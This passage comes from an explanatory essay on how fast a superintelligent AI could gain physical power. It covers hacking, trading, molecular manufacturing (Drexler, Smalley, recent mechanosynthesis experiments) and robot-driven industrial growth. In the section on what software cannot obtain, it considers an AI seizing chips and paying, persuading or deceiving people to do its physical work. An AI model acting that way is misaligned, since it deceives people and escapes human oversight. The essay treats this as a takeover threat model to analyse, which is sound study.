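But installing repairs takes time. A hospital can't switch off its equipment in the middle of an operation, and some old machines will never get an update. If a company with 1,000 computers updates 99% of them within a day, an attacker still has ten to choose from. After the December results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

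In a hard takeoff, defenders probably wouldn't have the newest AI. If effective compute doubled every day, a security team's ten-day-old system would have about a thousandth of the newest system's effective compute. Defenders would have a much better chance in a takeoff lasting months, if developers gave them early access to each new model and they had time to act on what it found.

### Technology research

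Software can do the thinking part of research, which is nearly all of the work in mathematics and computer science, as the proofs of 2026 showed. An AI could also design a drug, a chip or a robot on existing computers, but somebody would have to make and test it.

Surveillance would be the quickest to develop of the uses Bostrom had in mind because, unlike new weapons and spacecraft, it wouldn't need factories. The world is already full of cameras, phones and microphones, so an AI with access to them would need only better software to interpret what they record.

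### Economic productivity

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid work AI could do over the internet. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

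An AI that could run millions of copies of itself might earn a lot from freelance work, but its earnings wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of copies. With a success rate of 41.3%, it would still fall short on more than half of the projects, so clients would have to check its work. Prices would also fall if millions of new workers competed for the same projects. And clients take days to choose a freelancer, review the result and pay.

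Financial trading would be quicker. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* worried that an AI trader could collect a large share of the world's wealth before anyone stopped it. Another replied that governments would first shut down electronic trading and make people buy shares in person. Money is useful only while banks, courts and sellers honour it, and a bank or court could freeze an account much faster than an AI could spend trillions of dollars.

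### What software cannot obtain by itself

A superintelligence confined to computers would still depend on people for electricity, cooling and repairs. Hacking could give it more chips, but only ones that already exist. If it seized ten times as much computing power as it started with, it would gain about as much effective compute as AI developers have recently added each year. Many of those chips would also be in scattered machines with slow connections, which are poorly suited to training a large model.

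To change anything physical, the AI would have to control machines already connected to a network or get people to do the work. It could pay, persuade or deceive them, and many might never know they were working for an AI. But people work more slowly than an AI, and they sometimes ask questions or call the police. If the AI needed a new kind of machine, making the parts could take weeks, even though it could send the plans to a workshop in seconds.

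## Could it build machines atom by atom?

An AI that could make its own machines would no longer depend on human factories. The best-known idea for how it might do this is molecular manufacturing, in which machines a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across place atoms precisely and can build more machines of the same kind. People would have to help make the first one, but after that the AI could in principle produce chips, robots and power supplies from simple chemicals without buying anything or hiring anyone. Writers who expect a hard takeoff to make AI independent of human industry therefore often choose molecular manufacturing as the next step.

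### Drexler's nanofactory

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea of building machines atom by atom in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas until they collide, and chemists influence the result by choosing the ingredients, temperature and pressure. Drexler imagined "assemblers" that would instead bring two reactive molecules together at a chosen point so that they react only there, a process called mechanosynthesis.

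Drexler's more technical *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a factory that would fit on a desk. Tiny arms would join molecules into small parts, and larger arms would join those into bigger parts, until the product was large enough to see. He summarised the design in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, published in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003).

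Drexler expected such a factory to be fast because small parts have less distance to travel. An arm one metre long that moves at one metre per second takes a second to travel its own length. An arm a millionth of that size, moving at the same speed, takes a millionth of a second. A factory with parts a million times smaller could therefore produce its own weight in goods a million times as often. If an ordinary factory takes a year to do this, the miniature one would take about half a minute.

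Drexler also calculated that each reaction could take about a millionth of a second and be as reliable as a switch in a computer. Molecules vibrate more than a trillion times a second, so two molecules in the right position would collide about a million times in that time.

At a million atoms a second, a machine made of a billion carbon atoms could build a copy of itself in about 17 minutes. If every copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion machines after ten hours, weighing about a milligram in total. With enough energy and raw material, they would weigh more than a tonne nine hours later.

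By 2003 Drexler was stressing that his factories would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The factories could still build more factories, so their number could still double repeatedly, but they would need supplies. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that has tried to develop the idea, describes a factory that would run mainly on natural gas, propane or acetylene and would also need electricity and cooling. An AI with one nanofactory would still depend on the power grid until it had built another source of electricity.

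### Smalley's objections

Smalley had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that assemblers were impossible. An assembler would have to control every atom in a reaction, but its fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into such a small space. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley as writing that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

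Drexler replied that none of his designs had fingers. Enzymes speed up reactions and ribosomes build proteins without gripping each atom separately. The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so positioning the molecule is enough. Smalley answered that a molecule would need even more fingers because it has many atoms. This objection fails because ribosomes position molecules all the time.

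Smalley did accept that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, and the Foresight Institute treated this as a concession. He then asked how a machine could use enzymes to make anything useful. He argued that enzymes work in water, and that life's water-based chemistry cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He also asked how the machine would detect a damaged enzyme or correct a mistake.

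Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring the molecules together, as random motion does in a liquid. Chemists can already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without living cells. Computers and spare components would deal with errors and breakdowns, as they do in other factories.

Smalley still disagreed, writing that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually in the wrong way. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. Drexler had said that engineers could respond to a wrong result by changing the conditions or choosing a different product, but Smalley expected the reactions that worked reliably to form "a very, very short list".

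This last objection was the best, because no one could answer it from general principles. Enzymes show that precise chemistry is possible, but not that mechanical positioning alone is enough for the reactions a nanofactory needs. Only experiments could show how long the list was, and in 2003 hardly any had been done.

### The 2006 review

The US Congress asked for an independent opinion on a related question, whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. A National Research Council expert committee answered in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), which also considers Drexler's proposals.

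In self-assembly, molecules fit themselves together without a machine to position them. The committee found that this already worked for materials and simple devices. But simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so it fails more often as products get more complicated. If each part goes in correctly 99.9% of the time, a product with 1,000 parts comes out perfect 37% of the time. With 10,000 parts, that happens about once in 22,000 attempts.

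The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science but found them hard to evaluate, because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. It concluded that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency of such factories could not "be reliably predicted at this time". A calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it, and the tools for making these structures did not exist.

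The committee compared Drexler's work to two other pieces of visionary engineering, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and recent studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee did not guess whether molecular manufacturing would turn out more like rockets or space elevators.

It did give a rough timetable for a different route, in which chipmakers keep shrinking the patterns they print on silicon. The most advanced factories were then making features about 90 nanometres wide. If that width halved every five years, it would reach the scale of single atoms after about 40 years, in the mid-2040s. Chipmakers could then make atomically fine patterns on a surface, which would be a much smaller achievement than building a factory that can copy itself.

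### What biology already shows

Living cells prove that molecular machines can build things and reproduce, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes can make almost any protein, given the right instructions. A bacterial ribosome is about 20 nanometres across and links amino acids at a rate of up to about 20 a second, with roughly one mistake in every few thousand amino acids.

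These machines are much slower than the ones Drexler proposed. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo around cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, while Drexler's arms would perform a million operations a second. Biology therefore shows that self-copying molecular factories are possible, but not that they could copy themselves in minutes from any convenient raw material.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers could do better than evolution by using stronger materials and replacing inefficient designs. The forces that fold a protein are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Weak forces suited evolution because a small random change to a protein often produces a slightly different protein that still works. Evolution also cannot scrap a design and start again. In giraffes, a nerve between the brain and the throat runs all the way down the neck and back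 up, because it evolved from a nerve that took a direct route in fish.

This is a good reason to think better molecular machines are possible, but not to think existing proteins could build them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that proteins can produce materials much harder than themselves, such as bone. But cells grow bone in water, using chemistry that evolution refined over a very long time, and no known organism builds with diamond.

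Machines that reproduced outside a factory would also have to find their materials. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine that needed large amounts of something rarer would run out sooner.

People have already built simple machines from DNA and other large molecules. titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) describes several, including DNA that folds into cubes and flasks, and a DNA device that attacked tumours in mice. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and lets it go when the acidity of the solution changes. Chemists have also built "nanocars" with molecules for wheels. The fastest travelled 300 nanometres an hour, so it would take about eight years to cross the width of a finger.

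More recent work on DNA has focused on making larger structures more reliably. The newsletter MNT Weekly Delta (2026) reports new design rules for folding DNA faster and with fewer failures, and software for designing DNA structures about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Such structures could become useful frames for molecular machines, but they cannot build anything themselves.

AI-designed proteins have a similar limitation. The binders Claude designed, for example, only have to stick to their targets. A protein that builds things would have to pick up the right molecule, put it in the right place, let go, and repeat this on command.

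### A nanofactory within weeks?

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined how an AI might get from proteins to molecular manufacturing within weeks. The AI would design proteins that formed a primitive molecular machine, use that machine to help build a better one from tougher materials, and repeat the process until it had the kind of technology Drexler described. Yudkowsky has since called a scenario like this a lower bound. He thinks a superintelligence would probably find a better method, but that this one would be enough to make it independent of human infrastructure.

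The argument for this scenario rests mainly on speed. Human researchers spend months thinking between experiments. An AI that thought thousands of times as fast would have its next design ready almost at once, so only the physical steps would take time. Laboratories can already make a new protein within days.

The total time would then depend on how often the designs failed. Suppose the AI needs five generations of machines, and making and testing each design takes three days. The process takes 15 days if every design works the first time, but 300 days if each generation needs 20 attempts, one after another. Testing many designs at once would help, but not when the AI has to learn from one failure before it can design the next attempt.

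One part of the scenario, predicting the shape a protein will fold into, looks more plausible than it did in 2008. Nobody could do it reliably then, and critics doubted that even a superintelligence could with realistic computers. AlphaFold can now do it for many proteins. But to design a machine unlike anything in nature, the AI would also have to predict how the machine's many proteins would move and react together.

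### The case against "diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky later described the end product as "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made of something like diamond. The computational physicist titotal, who disputed the falling-apple argument, looked into how far scientists had got in building anything like them.

The most serious attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to build complex structures, find a way to do this many times in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. titotal found about a dozen journal articles from the project, all theoretical.

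Only one experimental team had joined, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It gave up on diamond after ten months. Researchers need an image that shows individual atoms on the surface to know whether an atom has landed in the right place, and apparently only one group had ever managed this with diamond. This problem had not shown up in any of the calculations.

The chemistry was difficult even in theory. To place two carbon atoms on a surface, a tool has to bond to the pair, bond the pair to the surface and then break its own bond without pulling the pair off. titotal compares this to laying bricks with a hand that is glued to each brick. In one simulation, the tool failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal thought unlikely. Two tools could also fuse if they touched.

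titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if it was possible at all. AI would speed up the work, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out what had gone wrong with the last experiment.

Some readers objected that this missed the point, because Yudkowsky was talking about a superintelligence. The criticism is partly fair, since titotal's detailed analysis covers only the next decade or so and assumes no intelligence explosion. The 60-year figure is therefore weak evidence about a world with one. But titotal replied, also correctly, that the physical difficulties are evidence about what any AI would face. Greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a diamond surface easier to see, for example, although a cleverer scientist might invent a better microscope.

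Other readers defended a weaker version of the original claim. One suggested that an AI could wait months or even years for its calculations, which may be true, but the takeover would then no longer happen within weeks. Another thought that highly engineered bacteria would be dangerous enough without any diamond. Readers then argued about whether the failure of one scenario matters if others remain. It should matter a little, since Yudkowsky chose this scenario as an especially clear example, but it cannot show that every other scenario would fail.

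### Placing atoms in 2025 and 2026

titotal had suggested that work on silicon might have been more useful than work on diamond, and this turned out to be right. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now done mechanosynthesis on silicon in a series of experiments. As the newsletter article *Mechanosynthesis* points out, Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors, so the experiments continue their earlier theoretical work.

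The company uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp needle over a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this setup in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, using a probe with a flat silicon end and scattering tall molecules over the surface below it. Each molecule acts as an upward-pointing needle of known structure and can also react with the probe.

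To add carbon, the researchers use a molecule that holds a pair of carbon atoms at its top, under a protective iodine atom. They remove the iodine with a voltage and line the molecule up with a chosen spot on the silicon. Then they turn off the voltage and bring the two together, moving 0.05 nanometres closer on each attempt, until a new image shows a change. If the reaction goes well, the carbon pair stays on the silicon when they pull the molecule away. Each molecule can deliver only one pair, so they use a new molecule for each pair.

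In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) did this on bare silicon and also removed silicon atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) covered the silicon with hydrogen and exposed only the spots where they wanted carbon to attach.

| Operation | Successes | Rate | Source |
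|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% | Barrera and colleagues |
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |
| Add a carbon pair at a prepared spot | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Add a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
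| Extend one pair into a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |

These results answer part of Smalley's last objection. Simple mechanical motion in a vacuum, without enzymes or water, can produce the intended reaction more than 90% of the time. The results also supersede titotal's remark that placing even one carbon pair had proved too hard, although that remark was about diamond. But the reliable reactions are still as few as Smalley predicted, and they involve only hydrogen, carbon and silicon.

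The largest carbon pattern that Cowie and colleagues report is an X made of 18 atoms. Errors would make much larger ones difficult. The chance that all four carbon steps in the table succeed in a row is about 70%. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, the chance of placing 100 pairs without a mistake is about one in a thousand. Removing silicon worked in all 163 attempts, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate of about 2%. Error correction would help, and Blue and colleagues have made a start by removing a stray silicon atom that one of their reactions left behind.

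Speed is a bigger problem. The researchers don't report how long each transfer takes, but they have to take a new image after every attempt. Even at one transfer a minute, placing a billion carbon atoms in pairs would take about 950 years. At the speed Drexler calculated, it would take about eight minutes. Closing that gap would require much faster tools or an enormous number of tools working at once, and nobody has demonstrated either.

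The equipment is also far from a desktop factory. The carbon experiments took place in a vacuum at −269 °C, though removing silicon also worked at −196 °C. All of the results come from one company that hopes to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues treat the underlying data as the company's intellectual property.

### How much trial and error would it take?

People can correctly calculate what is physically possible long before they can build it. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that all the books in the world would fit into a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide, at 100 atoms per bit. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as a successful prediction of how far computers could shrink. But more than six decades later, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card holds only about a 57th as much, in a space nearly five times as wide. An AI might get from a calculation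 to a working device much faster than people have, but only if it could replace most of their experiments with thought.

CBN's experiments give some idea of when that is possible. When Blue and colleagues pulled their tool away from the silicon, either of two bonds could break. They calculated that the bonds differed in strength by only about half a per cent, so they could not be sure from calculation alone which would break. The tool left the carbon behind about half the time on bare silicon, but almost every time at the prepared spots on hydrogen-covered silicon.

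Calculations worked much better when the difference was larger. To make a tool for removing silicon, Blue and colleagues used a carbon atom instead of a germanium atom to hold the carbon pair, which made that bond about 5% stronger. They also shortened the molecule's legs. They expected the new tool to keep its carbon and pull silicon atoms out of the surface, and it did in all 163 attempts. An AI could similarly search for reactions with a wide margin for error, and it would need fewer experiments than an AI that had to use whatever reactions were available.

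Better simulations would widen the choice. titotal points out that the equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for large groups of atoms, and that good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. One commenter replied that large numbers of AI researchers would probably find faster approximations. Another said that an AI might need far more computing power to design nanotechnology, and need nanotechnology to get that power.

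Simulations also have to include everything that matters, so they are little help with a contaminated sample or a surface that nobody can see unless the AI already knows to look for the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would have to run some physical tests, but doubt that this would slow it down much. Their view is more plausible for protein machines, because biology supplies thousands of working examples and laboratories can test many designs at once. There are no working examples of a nanofactory, and every step from an 18-atom pattern to a factory that can copy itself might bring failures that nobody has seen before.

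An AI could make and test at most one or two generations of new molecules in a takeoff that lasted days, but it could run dozens of rounds of experiments in one that lasted months. That might be enough to produce useful protein machines and a much longer list of reliable reactions, but a complete nanofactory would require an extraordinary run of designs that worked almost the first time. Until it had a nanofactory, the AI would depend on human laboratories, and titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of noticing such a project and stopping it if they looked for it.

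One of titotal's readers asked why an AI would start with such small machines. If machines can copy themselves, it might be easier to begin with large ones made of parts people already know how to produce.

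## How fast could factories and robots multiply?

Factories already make nearly everything a new factory needs, from steel and motors to machine tools, but they can't make the workers. If robots and AI could do all the work, factories could build their own workers, and output could keep doubling without any growth in the human workforce. This process is called the industrial explosion, and unlike molecular manufacturing, it doesn't depend on new chemistry.

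World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that the number of self-copying robots might at first double in about a year. They expect this growth to start later than the intelligence explosion and to be slower. Even with a perfect robot design, a company would need years to build millions of robots, whereas a developer can run millions of copies of a trained AI at once.

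### People first, then robots

In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers. Workers wear cameras and microphones so that AI can watch the work, advise each person and reorganise the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double, as people who had lost office jobs looked for other work. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

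That figure extrapolates from the gaps between today's average and best workers and firms. It may be much too high, because firms also differ for reasons that good advice can't change, such as location. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving cites evidence that management, research, information technology and workers' education explain only about a third of the productivity gap between factories. But this stage needs hardly any new machines, so it is the most likely to make a difference within months.

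In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Some factories would make motors, others machine tools, and together they would produce everything needed for more factories and robots, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, which could be faster still.

### Where the one-year figure comes from

Davidson and Hadshar reached their estimate in two ways. One starts from US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They shorten this to a year or less because they think AI would run the factories much better.

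The other is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost assumes the factories already exist, and building new ones within five months would be very expensive. Allowing for this gives one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar again reduce the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace expensive human planning and design. Elsewhere in the note they write "a few years", so the one-year figure is only a rough guide.

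Binder reached a similar answer from much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the machinery that steelmakers buy and the steel that machinery makers buy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines these tables with figures on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, to find how fast the whole system could copy itself at most. The table gives the results for factories that run around the clock, with pauses for maintenance. Each row also includes the obstacles in the rows above.

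| Obstacle added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and chips | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

These are engineering estimates because they use production methods that already work on a large scale, but the assumption that robots costing $30,000 each could do all the physical work is an extrapolation. The price matters less than whether robots can do the work. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the estimate in the second row would rise only from 11 months to 18.

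Today's economy has the same machines but grows far more slowly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder explains that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them.

### Why the first doubling matters most

Small differences in doubling time soon become enormous differences in output. This table shows an economy's output as a multiple of today's, assuming it doubles at a steady pace.

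| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 1 month | 64 | 4,096 | 69 billion |

The largest numbers are impossible on Earth. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,100 times the energy people use, according to figures in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). An economy that doubled every month would need all of that sunlight after about ten months, unless production became more energy-efficient.

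In a takeoff that lasts months, the speed of later doublings hardly matters. If the first doubling of output takes a year, output rises by only about 40% in the first six months, even if the second doubling would take a week.

The first doubling would also be the slowest. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's US economy, which makes many consumer goods but few of the machines that make other machines. Production of machinery and metals could double within months. Electricity production, which every industry depends on, would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. Even with no construction delays and no growth in consumption, its first doubling would take 2.4 years.

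A small group of automated factories could grow faster than this by buying materials and power from the rest of the economy. How much it could do within months would depend partly on how many capable robots existed at the start.

### Robots in 2026

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two lower counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000. A Chinese industry report gives a figure of more than 40,000 for China alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

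IDC's growth rate means that shipments were doubling about every five months. The numbers were tiny, however, and the robots were not building one another, so this was not yet an industrial explosion. Suppose there were 50,000 fully capable robots and their number doubled every month. After six months there would be 3.2 million, equal to about 2% of the US workforce. They could run some important factories, but not a whole economy.

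Existing robots are also far less capable than that. At a Beijing conference in August, humanoids sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt, and Liao (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that manufacturers were trying them out on factory lines. Binder mentions robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He argues that the hardware is already good enough, since people have used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction, and that it lacks an AI able to control it. If he is right, robots could become much more useful soon after a software takeoff, but somebody would still have to build them.

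### What could slow it down?

Metals are a weaker limit on growth than they might seem. Binder finds that growth would hardly slow even if copper and nickel mines needed two or three times as much equipment, because mining makes up only about 1% of US output.

Energy is a bigger problem. Building an economy four times as large as today's would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. With solar power and batteries instead of fossil fuels, Binder's doubling time rises from 11 months to about 18, before he allows for construction delays or consumption. That is much longer than the 12 months in his summary, which makes a milder assumption about energy. He also agreed with a reader that the four hours of battery storage in this calculation would not be enough. An economy that doubled every year would therefore probably have to burn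 a lot of fossil fuel.

Construction time matters more as growth speeds up. Suppose an economy would grow at a rate k if new factories started work at once, but each actually starts after a delay of τ (tau) years. Its growth rate g is then given by

g = k e^(−gτ)

If new factories take six months to build, an economy that would otherwise double every year doubles about every 16 months, and one that would otherwise double every month doubles every 3.4 months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Doubling within weeks would therefore require much faster construction as well as better robots.

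Chips could be another bottleneck. One of Binder's readers argued that the most advanced chip plants might be especially hard to multiply because they are so complex and take so long to equip. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long delays by starting more plants at once. But he had not studied the question in detail. His method is also poorly suited to it, because the tables show spending on chipmaking but not whether ten times the spending would buy ten times as many specialised machines.

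Some jobs might be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder calculates that output could grow twentyfold without more workers, because everyone else could move to the remaining task. The arithmetic is the same as in Jones's argument about weak links. It leaves out the time people would need to learn their new jobs.

Governments could also refuse permission. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this would work for long, because the economic and military rewards would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machinery, but smugglers got both out. This is a good reason to doubt that regulation could stop an industrial explosion for decades. But if a takeoff lasted only months, an ordinary planning dispute could last longer than the takeoff.

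Another of Binder's readers asked who would buy so many goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could support three or four doublings. Beyond that, growth might depend on an arms race or some other vast project. One person who responded to Forethought's podcast interview with Binder said that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood".

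### How much faster could it get?

The estimates of faster growth rest on increasingly speculative evidence.

| What doubles | Time | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The world's robots, most recently | 6 years | historical record |
| An automated economy using current methods | about 1 year | engineering estimate |
| The same economy using methods suited to cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months | engineering estimate with uncertain adjustments |
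| A solar power system designed to copy itself quickly | 10 days to a month | engineering estimate for an untested design |
| Robots near the limit of Earth's energy supply | hours to days | extrapolation |

The estimate of four to eight months comes partly from removing things that only human workers need, such as offices and drivers' cabs. Binder also assumes older production methods. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each tonne of steel, which would be an advantage if robot workers were cheap. Machines could also be flimsier, since there is little point in building them to last 30 years if the economy doubles every few months.

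The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same idea to solar power. Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy that went into making them, partly because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder's design would last one year and use far less material. It depends on a type of solar cell that nobody has yet deployed on a large scale. Unless engineers found substitutes, it would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium after a few doublings of world energy use. The estimate covers only the power system and the factories that build it, and Binder thinks robots and chips might take longer to multiply.

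Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate from learning curves, which show how costs fall as production rises. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the figure is three, as it is for the economy as a whole, and the first doubling takes a year, then the tenth takes about six weeks and all ten take about 4.4 years.

They then extend the curves until Earth has 100 trillion robots, which they estimate would use 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet. Their middle case gives a doubling time of a few hours, and their most aggressive case gives less than a second. No factory could build a robot in less than a second, so at least the steepest curve must fail long before that point. As a check, they look at animals. Rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the limit.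 But fruit flies only have to make more fruit flies from food that is already there, while an industrial economy also has to make chips, steel and power stations.

### Explosive economic growth

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output rises in one year to at least 30% above its previous peak. At that rate, output would double about every 2.6 years, so explosive growth could happen without a hard takeoff. They estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

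Erdil and Besiroglu argue that more machines and better ideas would reinforce each other. Bloom and colleagues' data imply that r, the returns to research effort, is only about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. Doubling all research to date would therefore raise productivity by about 25%, far too little for research to speed itself up. In an automated economy, however, extra output would also pay for more robots and factories. Growth would accelerate if doubling the robots, AI and equipment alone raised output at least 1.6-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu think it probably would, unless land or something else that people can't produce became scarce.

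Cheap AI workers could produce explosive economic growth even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that computing power equal to a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker. At that price, investing 20% of output would produce explosive growth. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, so it applies better to office work than to factories.

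Automation could also cause a single large jump in output. Annual growth during the jump would depend as much on how fast tasks are automated as on how many are. In one of their examples, AI does 90% of all tasks at almost no cost and output rises a hundredfold. That is growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, or 26%, just short of explosive, if it takes 20. If the tasks could not substitute for one another at all, output would rise only tenfold, which over ten years is also 26% a year.

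Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation, scarce resources or slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they don't rule out any of them. They find slow automation one of the more convincing objections, particularly if general-purpose robots prove hard to develop. Much of their disagreement with Jones is about how soon machines will take over the last essential tasks.

### Beyond Earth

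Self-copying factories could expand to use more sunlight than reaches Earth. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, roughly ten trillion times as much power as people use. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how machines might collect much of this power by taking apart the planet Mercury and using the material to build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun.

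The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, that a tenth of this energy is used to launch material into space, and that half of the material is suitable for collectors. The first panels could then launch enough material in five years for roughly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. If the area grew about 700-fold every five years, six cycles would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun. In their simulation, the process takes 31 years, and most of the planet is dismantled in the last four.

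The figures for sunlight and for the energy needed to lift material off Mercury are sound engineering estimates. The claim that machines could do all the mining, manufacturing and repairs without people is an extrapolation, because nobody has built a fully self-copying factory even on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg also allow five years to turn rock into working collectors, so none of the new power would be available during a takeoff of days or months.

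Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that, once the swarm is complete, six hours of the Sun's output could launch fusion-powered probes at 80% of the speed of light towards about 760 million galaxies. Each probe would carry a machine able to copy itself from the material of an asteroid, and the copies would spread to other stars. The six-hour figure depends on this machine weighing only 30 grams. They chose that weight partly because an acorn of about one gram can grow into an oak, although an acorn also needs soil, water and air. With a 500-tonne machine, based on a cautious design from 1980, the launches would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

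## What do the detailed scenarios predict, and would the first system dominate?

Anyone who writes a full scenario, rather than a forecast about one technology, has to decide what comes first, how long each step takes and who is in control at the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did this in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, also a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

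| | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | The Sable story |
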